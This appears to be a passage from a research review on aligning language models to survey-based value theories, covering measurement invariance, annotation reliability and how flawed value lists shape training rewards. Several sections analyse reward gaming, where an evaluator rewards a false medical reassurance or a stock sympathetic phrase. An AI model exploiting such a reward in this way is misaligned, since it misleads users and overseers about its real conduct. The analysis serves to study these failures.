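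The Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the same survey, reduces each country's values to two scores. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and participation. Two scores are easy to use as an alignment target, but two countries can get the same scores from different answers, and a model can match a country's scores by changing its answers on religion while its answers on family remain wrong. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods also concluded in 2016 that value scales built from the survey were not comparable across its full range of countries.

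Geert Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and "power distance" (how far people accept unequal power), come from surveys of IBM employees, mostly around 1970. Critics, notably the management scholar Brendan McSweeney, object that one company's staff can't represent a nation and that some of the national samples were tiny. The dimensions also aren't meant to describe individuals. Hofstede derived them from correlations between countries' averages, and two attitudes can be correlated across countries without being correlated among individuals. A chatbot that assumes a user is a collectivist because they come from a "collectivist" country makes a mistake Hofstede warned against.

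### A false gap between two countries

Suppose a developer wants separate models for countries A and B and measures benevolence with questions answered on a scale from 1 to 6. People in the two countries hold the value equally strongly, so both countries have the same average on the construct, which is set to zero as a reference point. The loading is also the same in both, at 0.8. But people in country B consider it rude to give a low mark to a description of a helpful person, which raises the intercept there by 0.5.

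The survey mean is the intercept plus the loading times the average on the construct:

- Country A: 4.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 4.0
- Country B: 4.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 4.5

To turn these means into targets, the developer needs to convert the survey's 1 to 6 scale into the −1 to +1 scale used for labelled text. One simple way is to subtract the midpoint, 3.5, and divide by 2.5. Suppose the other nine values have a survey mean of 4.0 in both countries.

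| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True average for benevolence | 0 | 0 |
| Survey mean for benevolence | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Target for benevolence | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Target for each of the other nine values | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The straight-line distance between the two target vectors is 0.2, and all of it comes from the intercept. If the reward compares the target with a model's average label over many answers, model A reaches its target for benevolence when 20 in every 100 answers support the value and none oppose it. Model B needs 40 supporting answers and none opposing. Successful training would make model B express benevolence twice as often as model A, even though there is no difference in values between the two targets.

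A larger survey wouldn't help, because with 1,500 respondents per country and a standard deviation of 1, the gap is already about fourteen times its standard error. The developer would have strong statistical grounds to think the gap was real.

Centring wouldn't remove the gap either, because people in B give higher marks only for benevolence. It would cut the false gap from 0.5 to 0.45, but would also create a false gap of 0.05 on each of the other nine values, with B scoring lower than A.

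Even a test for scalar invariance might miss the error. If only one of the three benevolence items had a higher intercept in B, it would stand out against the other two. But if all three intercepts are 0.5 higher and all three loadings are 0.8, the answers from B look exactly as they would if people there valued benevolence 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 units more. To tell these two cases apart, the developer would need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as how people in both countries rate the kindness of the same fictional person.

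### Does failed invariance matter?

Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers give too much weight to failed invariance tests. They reasoned that on a scale that ends at 6, a population with an average of 5.8 has little room to vary, so its items can't correlate in the same way as those of a population with an average of 3.5. Loadings will then come out unequal even if everyone understands the questions the same way. They also argued that the failures seem to matter little in practice, because national scores that fail the tests still correlate as expected with other facts about countries, such as how democratic they are.

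The arithmetic is correct, so a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But this doesn't help in the example, where the two countries have the same true average, neither survey mean is close to the end of the scale, and the shift comes from how people answer.

The practical argument can be tested by adding more countries. Suppose countries' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the survey's scale, and their intercepts vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The survey means then correlate with the true averages at

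0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.89

If the true averages correlate at 0.80 with democracy, the survey means will correlate with it at about 0.72. A political scientist studying the correlation would rightly be content with that, but the developer uses the individual scores for A and B, and the gap between those is as false as before. The correlation could even rise if the intercepts depended on something related to democracy, such as schooling, so a strong correlation doesn't prove that the scores are accurate.

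Welzel and his colleagues have a good defence of using national averages to study how values relate to other things across many countries, but it doesn't cover training a model to reproduce one country's average.

### Six models and nineteen populations

Differences in how people use a scale may also explain some puzzling results from Münker, who had models answer the MFQ-2 as if they were people from 19 populations. He used six open versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 123 billion parameters, all now outdated, and ran each 50 times per population.

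He concludes that the models flatten moral differences between cultures and represent Western populations better than others. The flattening varied a lot between models. For Mistral 7B, the country named in the prompt made no significant difference on 34 of the 36 items, while for Qwen 2.5 7B it made a difference on all but two. The small Qwen model was closer to people's answers than the large one, so size didn't reliably help.

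His own figures don't support the conclusion about Western populations. Averaged over the six models, the gap between the models' ratings and people's was 1.57 for the five European populations and 1.42 for the five African ones. Without Mistral 7B, which did worst overall, the gaps were 1.17 and 0.90, a larger difference in the same direction. Something is also wrong with the measure, because several of the reported gaps exceed 4, which is impossible for an average difference between ratings from 1 to 5. The figures are therefore at best a rough guide to which populations the models matched more closely.

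In Münker's analysis, Japan was the population furthest from five of the models and closest to Mistral 7B. This pattern could reflect a difference in moral outlook or in how people use rating scales. If Japanese respondents avoid high ratings, a model that rates everything high will appear far from Japan, and one that rates everything low will appear close without representing anything about Japan. The analysis doesn't separate these explanations, so training the other five models to close the gap might only teach them to give lower ratings.

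### Representation and human rights

Even a perfectly measured national average can be a bad target. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites the World Values Survey's question about whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents answered "never", compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that matched the average Tajik answer would tell some users that wife-beating can be justified.

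Zhou and colleagues tested whether models whose answers are less WEIRD also give more answers that conflict with human rights. Five models answered the survey's questions, and three models then judged each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and against regional charters for Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages, matched WEIRD countries least closely and had the highest share of answers that conflicted with the Universal Declaration (15.6%, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4). Zhou and colleagues conclude that making models more culturally representative increases the risk that they repeat discriminatory beliefs.

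The evidence for that trade-off is weak. The table shows the share of answers judged to violate each document for the most and least WEIRD of the five models, and for GPT-4.

| Document | GPT-3.5 (most WEIRD) | GPT-4 | BLOOM (least WEIRD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
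| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5 did worse than BLOOM under all three regional documents. GPT-4 did best throughout, but it was more capable than BLOOM in general and was also one of the three judges.

The judges also sometimes confused reporting a violation with approving of one. One question was how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections". GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this answer as a violation of political rights. An accurate answer about an authoritarian state would have failed too.

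The survey answers on wife-beating are reason enough to limit what a model takes from national averages, whether or not the trade-off is real. But a model can protect human rights without adopting all WEIRD values. African, Asian and Latin American states were among the 58 involved when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and many of the traits that make WEIRD people unusual, such as pairing "hair" with "beard", have nothing to do with rights. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights principles into the rules used to train a model. A developer could then use national surveys where those principles allow more than one answer, such as how much deference to show an elderly relative.

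## Labelling text with a theory's categories

Questionnaires describe people, but developers who want to train a model on a theory of values also need labels for sentences. Researchers get these labels from word lists, human annotators or language models. With all three methods, they assume that a construct found in people's answers also exists in text. Factor analysis groups survey items that the same people tend to endorse. People who value loyalty usually value authority too, but a sentence about a friend's betrayal need not mention anyone in charge. Two constructs can therefore be easier to tell apart in text than in people, or the reverse.

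Researchers can check whether people's words reflect their values by comparing the words they use with their questionnaire scores. *MFTCXplain* (2025), which introduces a multilingual benchmark on hate speech and moral reasoning, describes a 2021 study that did this. People who scored higher on care, fairness or purity used more of the words associated with that foundation, but people who scored higher on loyalty or authority did not. Counting authority words may therefore be a poor measure of how much a writer values authority.

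### Word lists

Vida and colleagues found the Moral Foundations Dictionary in 35 of the 92 papers they reviewed. The dictionary has 325 entries, each linking the beginning of a word to a foundation. For example, "venerat-" covers "venerated" and "veneration" and counts towards authority. A program counts the matches for each foundation and divides by the number of words in the text, so a 40-word post with two loyalty words scores 0.05 for loyalty.

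*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) compares this dictionary with two successors. Version 2.0 started from words its authors chose and added others that occur in similar contexts, for a total of 2,104 words. For the extended dictionary, more than 850 people highlighted the parts of news articles that expressed a foundation. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of times people highlighted the word when looking for that foundation. For example, "suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care.

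The lists lead to some strange mistakes. Version 2.0 has "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so a family story's scores depend on which parent is in it. It also labelled a post about giving up on a sister addicted to meth as being about authority, because the post contained one authority word, "refuses".

### Human annotators

People can use context, but they often disagree. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. At least three of their 13 trained annotators labelled each tweet for the virtue and vice of every foundation, such as care and harm. They measured agreement with kappa:

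κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The averages below cover all seven topics and combine each foundation's virtue and vice.

| Foundation | Average kappa | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Care | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.64 |
| Authority | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.54 |
| Purity | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.28 |

Hoover and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when a label is rare. They also report an adjusted version, which is often above 0.8, and call agreement "reasonably high". But much of that adjusted score comes from annotators agreeing that most tweets have nothing to do with purity. Suppose each annotator finds purity in 5% of tweets and kappa is 0.20. Two annotators will then agree on 92% of tweets, but when one sees purity, the other will see it only 24% of the time. The 24% figure matters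 more for training a model to recognize purity.

The annotators were undergraduates at one American university, and 10 of the 13 placed themselves on the liberal side. On a questionnaire scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care but 1.46 for purity, so most of them hardly shared the concern with purity that they were looking for in the tweets. Hoover and colleagues picked many of the tweets because their wording resembled a list of seed words for each foundation, so ordinary tweets probably fit the theory's categories less well.

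Some of the disagreement between annotators is systematic. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) trained a classifier on the same corpus that also learned each annotator's habits. Its predictions of individual annotators' labels were measured with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are correct) and recall (the share of relevant texts that are flagged). It scored 0.73, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that ignored who the annotator was. The gain was 0.17 for purity and 0.14 for authority, but only 0.05 for fairness. Random mistakes would not be predictable in this way, so the annotators seem to have had different but fairly consistent ideas of what counts as purity or authority. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics, so they couldn't test whether political differences explained the disagreement.

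Most developers still want one label per text, and that label can depend on how they combine the annotators' answers. Two annotators labelled a tweet about a "race war" as harm, while another chose care and fairness. Harm and care belong to the same foundation, so a majority vote gives care. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* instead counts a foundation if at least one annotator chose it, arguing that people are more likely to miss a moral concern than to imagine one. Under that rule, the tweet is also about fairness.

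*ValueNet* (2021) had 681 crowd workers judge everyday scenarios against Schwartz's values. For example, a boy wanting to impress his parents at a baseball game supports achievement. The workers agreed 64.9% of the time (kappa 0.48), and the dataset keeps only scenarios on which at least three gave the same answer. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the cases that would show where a value's boundaries are unclear. *Whose Values?* (2025) objects that research on detecting Schwartz's values in text uniformly assumes a single correct label.

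### Which Schwartz values models confuse

Language models are cheaper than human annotators, and their mistakes follow a pattern. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested how well 20 models could identify the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers chose these texts from a large pool that two other models had labelled, keeping only clear cases on which both models agreed. Two people then labelled every chosen text independently and picked the same value for 62.4% of them (kappa 0.58).

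On average, the models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the label was among their top three choices 89.2% of the time. Individual people matched the label 78.1% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 85.9%, but models had also produced the reference labels, so this doesn't show that it identifies the values better than people do.

Several of the confusions went mostly in one direction:

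| Reference value | Value chosen instead | Share of texts | Share in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models recognized universalism in less than half of the universalism texts. They tended to read concern for everyone as kindness between individuals. This may be because the prompt listed the values' names without definitions, while the human annotators had a guide. A model that takes "benevolence" in its everyday sense will apply it to strangers too, as happened in Value FULCRA's labels. Some models made this mistake much more often than others, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

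Confusions between neighbours on Schwartz's circle made up 50.9% of the errors, about twice what the models' general preferences for certain labels would produce. Some of these confusions were between values that factor analysis also fails to separate. Analysts of the European Social Survey had to merge universalism with benevolence and conformity with tradition, and the models confused both pairs. The analysts also merged power with achievement, but that pair isn't among the six confusions that Chetvergov and colleagues examined text by text.

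One of those six is security mistaken for power. In Beierlein and colleagues' German data, people who prized one of these values tended to give the other low priority. Yet a sentence about a strong state protecting its citizens could easily suggest both. Models confuse values that turn up in similar situations, while factor analysis merges values that the same people hold, and these are often but not always the same values.

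The match is worse for moral foundations. In Harper and Rhodes's British data, care was hardly distinguishable from fairness, but the Twitter annotators agreed best on these two foundations. Their kappas also can't show which foundations the annotators confused with each other. An annotator who missed authority may have chosen loyalty instead or seen nothing moral in the tweet.

Chetvergov and colleagues found that the errors don't cancel out in aggregate. The models' combined profile overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. A developer who inferred users' values from their posts could slightly overestimate how adventurous they are.

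### Morals with no value in them

In the Russian study, every text had to be labelled with one of the ten values. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, allowed the answer "none". They translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages and asked people to write the moral of each story, which produced 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, wrote another 392 and then judged which of Schwartz's values each moral expressed.

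| Judge | Human morals with no value | Model morals with no value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

One explanation is that Schwartz's list leaves out much of what people learn from stories. One Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you", which describes how the world works without recommending a goal. Another explanation is that the models write in a style that makes values easy to spot. Wu and Piper favour something like this. They found that the morals that models wrote expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's did, and rarer values such as power and hedonism less often.

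The results also depend on which model judges the text. Gemini must have assigned at least one value to nearly nine out of ten of the human morals to which GPT-4o assigned none. Each moral has ten labels, so the two judges' 85.3% agreement means they disagreed on about one and a half labels per moral on average. No human checked which labels were right. Both judges found the gap, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

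Wu and Piper may have widened the gap slightly by replacing the roughly 12% of human morals that looked too much like a model's work. But even if every discarded moral had expressed a value, GPT-4o's figure for people would have fallen only to about 32%.

A zero in a value vector can mean that the text expresses no value, that it expresses one missing from the list, or that the judge has a high threshold. If a developer builds a user's target from the user's own writing and compares it with a model's answers, some of the difference will come from how explicitly each text expresses values.

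### Votes and rankings in ValueFlow

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) try to make model labels more dependable by using several models and asking them easier questions. They arrange each theory's values in a hierarchy, and seven models vote on where a text belongs at each level. A category wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an option, and people settle the remaining cases. The models also vote on whether the text supports or opposes the value.

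Voting can remove errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that most of the panel shares. Different models in the Russian study tended to read universalism as benevolence, so a panel could well choose the wrong label.

To measure how strongly a text expresses a value, Kim and colleagues avoid asking for a score. They mostly show a model two texts and ask which supports the value more. They then estimate an intensity θ for each text that best explains all the comparisons:

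P(A ranks above B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

If A's intensity is one unit higher than B's, for example, A should win about 73% of their comparisons. Finally, they converted the intensities to a scale from −10 to +10. They compared this method with direct ratings on the same scale, using 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values.

| | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Texts whose score changed sign between models | 48% | 29% |
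| Average gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with ValueNet on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The average gap of 7.1 points covers more than a third of the scale, so a developer who relies on one model's ratings is taking a real risk, although a change of sign can be trivial, such as from +0.5 to −0.5. Rankings are clearly more reliable, but the evidence that they are also more valid is weaker, because agreement with human labels rose by only about four points and ValueNet had already dropped its disputed scenarios.

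Unlike ratings, rankings alone can't determine where support ends and opposition begins, because adding 3 to every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Kim and colleagues also estimate each value separately and warn that the scores share no common scale, so a +5 for security may be stronger or weaker than a +5 for benevolence. The distance reward described earlier adds up gaps across values, so it would need scores that are comparable.

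### Old labels, new text and revised theories

Labels are expensive, so researchers reuse them on new kinds of text. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works. Its annotators labelled 16,123 Reddit comments with the revised theory's categories, which replace fairness with equality and proportionality. The table shows F1 scores for BERT, a small language model often used for classification.

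| Foundation | Twitter to Twitter | Reddit to Twitter | Twitter to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

On tweets, the classifiers trained on Reddit comments scored 0.20 to 0.27 lower than those trained on tweets for four of the foundations, but 0.47 lower for fairness. The revised theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so Trager and colleagues counted a tweet as fairness if their classifiers found either one. This identified only 23% of the fairness tweets. The revision probably explains part of the larger gap for fairness, but the topics of the tweets may also contribute. About half of the Twitter corpus's fairness labels come from tweets about All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter and the Baltimore protests, where a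 classifier can learn to recognize the subject instead of the moral concern.

Transfer results also depend on how researchers train the classifier. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports nearly the same scores for fairness as Trager and colleagues, with the same two corpora. But its Twitter-trained classifiers found only 4% of the Reddit comments about care, compared with 35% in their test.

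Newer classifiers are better at ranking texts than at setting the score above which a text counts as expressing a foundation. *Less Is Moral* (2026) tests one called CHARM on eight datasets and reports its AUC. This is the chance that a text with a given foundation gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. CHARM's AUC was 0.91 on the Reddit corpus, 0.77 on Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, and 0.73 on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a benchmark for ethical dialogue systems. The lowest score was on the dataset closest to what alignment training needs. Other languages are also a problem because texts with moral labels are almost all in English, according to *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026).

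Revising the theory can make existing labels obsolete. Suppose an annotator labelled the sentence "Everyone who worked on this should get a fair share" as fairness, which the MFQ-2 splits into equality and proportionality. The sentence belongs under equality if a fair share means the same amount for everyone, and under proportionality if it means more for those who did more. Copying the old label to both categories would teach a model that the sentence supports both concerns, even though they can conflict. The only remedy is to label the sentence again, and even then annotators may disagree about what the writer meant.

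Merging new labels into old ones is much easier, so researchers tend to do that. Mformer's training data merges the Reddit corpus's equality and proportionality labels into fairness, treating both as special cases of it. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) likewise maps labels from an updated list of 20 Schwartz values back to the original ten, to use them with ValueNet. ValueFlow also uses the Reddit corpus, but its hierarchy puts equality under fairness and has no category for proportionality.

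## What training does with a flawed set of values

When researchers mislabel text in a study of online comments, they get a wrong percentage, but the same mistake in training changes the model, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward. How much damage a flaw does depends on the reward. For example, the reward outlined for Value FULCRA rises as an answer's value vector gets closer to the target in straight-line distance. This example assumes that scores can fall anywhere between −1 and +1.

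### Two labels for one construct

Suppose a target sets care, loyalty and authority to +1, and an evaluator's loyalty and authority scores always match because both pick up the same concern for the group. If an answer misses the target by c on care and by g on the group concern, its distance is

d = √(c² + g² + g²) = √(c² + 2g²)

The squared error on the group concern counts twice. Answer A below has no error on care and an error of 0.6 on the group concern. Answer B has an error of 0.8 on care and none on the group concern.

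| | Distance with one group label | Distance with two group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Answer B | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Giving loyalty two labels instead of one changes the higher-scoring answer from A to B. Training therefore favors a larger loss of care over a smaller loss of loyalty, even though nobody decided that loyalty matters more.

The way a list divides values affects their weights even when no two labels are exact duplicates. Universalism is one of Schwartz's ten original values but accounts for three of the nineteen in the refined list, so its share of a reward that weights every listed value equally rises from 10% to about 16%. Schwartz considers the number of values a matter of convenience, but under this reward it affects what the model learns.

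For each question, Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiply the relevance of each value (0, 0.5 or 1) by its priority for the user, then steer towards the two values with the highest products, rather than adding up errors over the whole list. This keeps irrelevant values out of an answer about boiling eggs, but near-duplicate values can still take both places. If a user scores 0.9 on caring, 0.8 on dependability and 0.7 on achievement, and asks a question that involves all three, the top two are caring and dependability, which are both halves of benevolence. If the list had a single benevolence value, achievement would get the second place.

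A developer could correct for duplicates with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between labels. If two standardized labels correlate at r and both miss by e in the same direction, their squared distance is 2e²/(1 + r). At r = 0.95 that is about 1.03e², so the error counts roughly once. But if they miss in opposite directions, the squared distance is 2e²/(1 − r), which is 40e² at the same r. When the labels measure the same thing, this disagreement is mostly noise, so the correction makes the reward much more sensitive to noise.

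The correlation also has to come from scored texts, because an evaluator may tell apart two constructs that people's questionnaire answers merge.

### A value missing from the list

The distance has no term for a value that isn't on the list, so how well an answer serves that value doesn't affect its reward. The six foundations of the MFQ-2, for instance, don't include accuracy. Suppose a user asks whether a herbal tea will cure her father's cancer. Answer A gently explains that it won't and scores 0.8 on care. Answer B says it might well work and scores 0.9. If both match the target on the other five foundations and the target for care is 1, their distances are 0.2 and 0.1, so the false answer gets the higher reward.

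If the list also includes accuracy, with a target of +1, and answer A scores +1 on it while answer B scores −1, then answer A's distance is still 0.2, but answer B's rises to √(0.1² + 2²) ≈ 2.0. Without the accuracy term, training would accept any loss of accuracy to gain a tenth of a point of care.

Leaving a value out is different from setting its target to zero, which penalizes answers that express the value. An omitted value can drift either way and may even improve if it tends to accompany a listed one. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits drift in general but doesn't specifically protect accuracy.

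### Two constructs under one label

Benevolence in Schwartz's refined theory consists of caring and dependability, which Wang and colleagues found on opposite sides of the map of values in China. Suppose an evaluator scores benevolence as the average of the two, the target is 0.5, and a model starts at zero on both. Learning sympathetic phrases is easier than learning to keep track of promises made earlier in a long task, so suppose a training step can raise caring by 0.6 or dependability by 0.2. The benevolence score would rise by 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the reward would favour sympathy three to one.

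Once caring reaches 1, the label reaches 0.5 and the distance is zero, so training has nothing left to correct even though dependability is still at zero. If each half had its own target of 0.5, the distance would have been 0.71 at both the start and the end, because caring went from 0.5 below its target to 0.5 above it while dependability stayed at zero.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into a mixed label of this kind in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector*. They wanted to find the direction in a model's activations (its internal numerical states) that corresponds to each of Schwartz's ten values. When they asked GPT-4o for texts that support or oppose security, the supporting texts were full of words like "digital", "online" and "financial". In those texts, 22 of the 25 most frequent words were not among the 25 most frequent in the opposing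 texts. A direction computed from such examples would mix security with talk about computers and money. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each supporting text to keep the scene but reverse the value, which reduced the number of unshared words from 22 to 8.

### Unreliable scores and Goodhart's law

Even a perfect list of values needs scores, and those contain errors. Classical test theory treats an observed score x as a true score plus random error. If scores have a mean of μ and a reliability of ρ, and the relation between true and observed scores is linear, then

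expected true score = μ + ρ(x − μ)

If scores have a reliability of 0.5, an answer chosen because it scored 2 units above the mean has an expected true score only 1 unit above the mean, because choosing by score favors lucky answers as well as good ones.

If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 30 answers will score about 2 above the mean on average. To expect a true gain of 2, a developer would need an observed score of 4, which takes the best of nearly 20,000 answers. Similarly, the scores from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's automatic rater correlated at 0.48 with human readers' scores, so an answer it scores 2 standard deviations above average should score only about 0.96 above average with readers.

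Reliability can also fall during training. As a model's answers become more alike, their true scores vary less, but the evaluator's errors stay as large. If the standard deviation of the true scores halves, a reliability of 0.5 drops to 0.2. An answer scoring 2 units above the new mean is then expected to have a true score only 0.4 units above it.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming for it. Systematic errors in the measure are more serious than random ones, because with random errors a higher score still means a better answer on average. If an evaluator gives full marks for benevolence whenever an answer contains "I'm here for you", training can raise the score with that phrase alone. A reliability estimate won't reveal this error, because the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

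### Success judged by the theory that supplied the target

*Model vs. User* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that fine-tuning on text labelled with Schwartz's values shifts models towards target profiles. But researchers usually measure the shift with the same values they used to set the target. If a label is mixed or incomplete, the test has the same flaw, so the results can show that a method gives researchers control over a label but not that the label means what its name suggests.

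Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, scored a prompt by how often the model's replies expressed a requested value. They gave an uncensored 13-billion-parameter model 1,000 everyday dialogues to continue. When the prompt named a value to align with, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The scores came from a program that detects Schwartz's values in text, which had an F1 of only 0.66 on test data. The score rose most for self-direction, which the program labelled correctly 52% of the time, and least for conformity (82%). Ten values are too few to establish a pattern, but some of the improvement may come from wording that triggers the program without expressing the requested value.

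Jin and colleagues' steering method has better evidence behind it. As the model writes each answer, the method adds just enough of a value's direction to the activations for a simple classifier to detect the value. When GPT-4o judged whether the answers prioritized that value, the success rate rose by a relative average of 29.6% across the ten values. Three human judges counted 79 to 87% of the answers as successes, compared with 47 to 52% for an earlier steering method and 30 to 43% for prompting. The result is therefore not specific to GPT-4o's judgments, although the humans were still judging the same ten values.

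The only independent test in that study measured knowledge, using four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The unsteered model scored 0.476. Steering every answer cut the score to 0.272, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues then added a filter that applied steering only to questions related to values, and the score recovered to 0.455. Testing only the ten values would have missed the damage because they don't include knowledge.

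#### How raising one value moves the others

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, studied how changing one value affects the rest of the list. Their dataset has 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action that supports or violates that value. Four models rated the actions before and after an intervention that raised security or lowered power, stimulation or hedonism. Chen and Shen then correlated the shifts in each pair of values across scenarios and combined the correlations into a single "tax".

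They conclude that interventions with similar gains can have substantially different taxes. With prompts, however, the gains ranged from −0.18 (a shift in the wrong direction) to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. The tax also seems small. The formula they print can't give a tax below 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself. If they left out those self-correlations, a tax of 0.12 means that the typical correlation between the shifts of two values was only about 0.04.

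Chen and Shen also compared two kinds of training aimed at lowering power in one small model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer one answer to another. They write that supervised fine-tuning achieved the higher gain, but the best gain in their figures was 0.125 for DPO and 0.029 for supervised fine-tuning.

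Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest taxes. This could mean that changing one of these values actually changes the others, or that the labels overlap, since analysts of the European Social Survey had to merge conformity with tradition. The tax can't distinguish a side effect from a duplicate label, and Chen and Shen scored every outcome with Schwartz's values. They cite Choi and colleagues (2025), who found that training models towards particular values could amplify harmful behaviour, the kind of side effect that a list of values may not capture.

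#### Choosing the cheapest intervention

Zhang and colleagues propose an "alignment prescription", which assigns each value the least resource-intensive intervention that moves it far enough. The options, from least to most intensive, are a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and further pre-training. A shift counts as large enough if it is comparable to typical differences between countries. They made prescriptions for ten values in two small models, then checked them on a second dataset.

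In 14 of 20 cases, the prescription matched the least resource-intensive intervention that worked. But a prompt was enough in 17, so a developer who always tried a prompt first would have done better without the prescription. Zhang and colleagues measured both the prescriptions and the results as movement on Schwartz's ten dimensions. They also checked that the models' answers stayed consistent, but that check doesn't show whether the answers got better.

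### Results measured outside the theory

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied how training a model to change its survey answers affects its behaviour. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's values and turned them into 16,000 survey questions with answers from 1 to 6. For each value, they fine-tuned a model to rate that value's statements 1 and all the others as before. A control model had the same training with no ratings changed, so any difference between it and a fine-tuned model should come from the new ratings.

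The first behavioural test used Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with one of the ten values and predicted the verdict of someone who cared little about that value. Two people checked 290 of these labels and mostly found them reasonable. The second test used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records points, power-seeking and harmful acts without using Schwartz's theory.

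| | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in new survey ratings of the target value | 2.26 | 2.39 | 2.57 |
| Shift in Reddit verdicts, average | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |
| Shift in Reddit verdicts, conformity | −3.58% | −2.39% | −3.04% |
| Change in game score after lowering achievement | −9.55 | −3.08 | −7.30 |
| Change in power measure after lowering power | −1.69 | +5.45 | 0.00 |

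Survey ratings changed a lot, but verdicts changed less. Qwen's verdicts changed by 18.50% on a scale where a complete switch to the opposite verdict counts as 200%, which equals a shift of about nine percentage points of probability from one verdict to the other. Lowering conformity moved verdicts slightly the wrong way in all three models, even though survey ratings for conformity had fallen by about 2 to 3 points.

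Nie and colleagues traced this failure to wording. About three-quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow" or "obey". When GPT-4o rewrote the statements in more active language, the shift became positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements in more restrained language changed Qwen's shift from +14.55% to −11.76%. The rewrites were supposed to preserve each statement's meaning, so the change of sign suggests that the models learned the statements' style along with the value.

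In the games, lowering achievement had the expected effect on all three models, which scored fewer points and committed fewer violations. Lowering power had mixed effects, and Llama even scored higher on the games' power measure. Nie and colleagues point out that their survey statements describe legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, while the games measure power-seeking and its harmful effects. Held-out survey questions couldn't have revealed this mismatch, because they used the same definition of power as the training.

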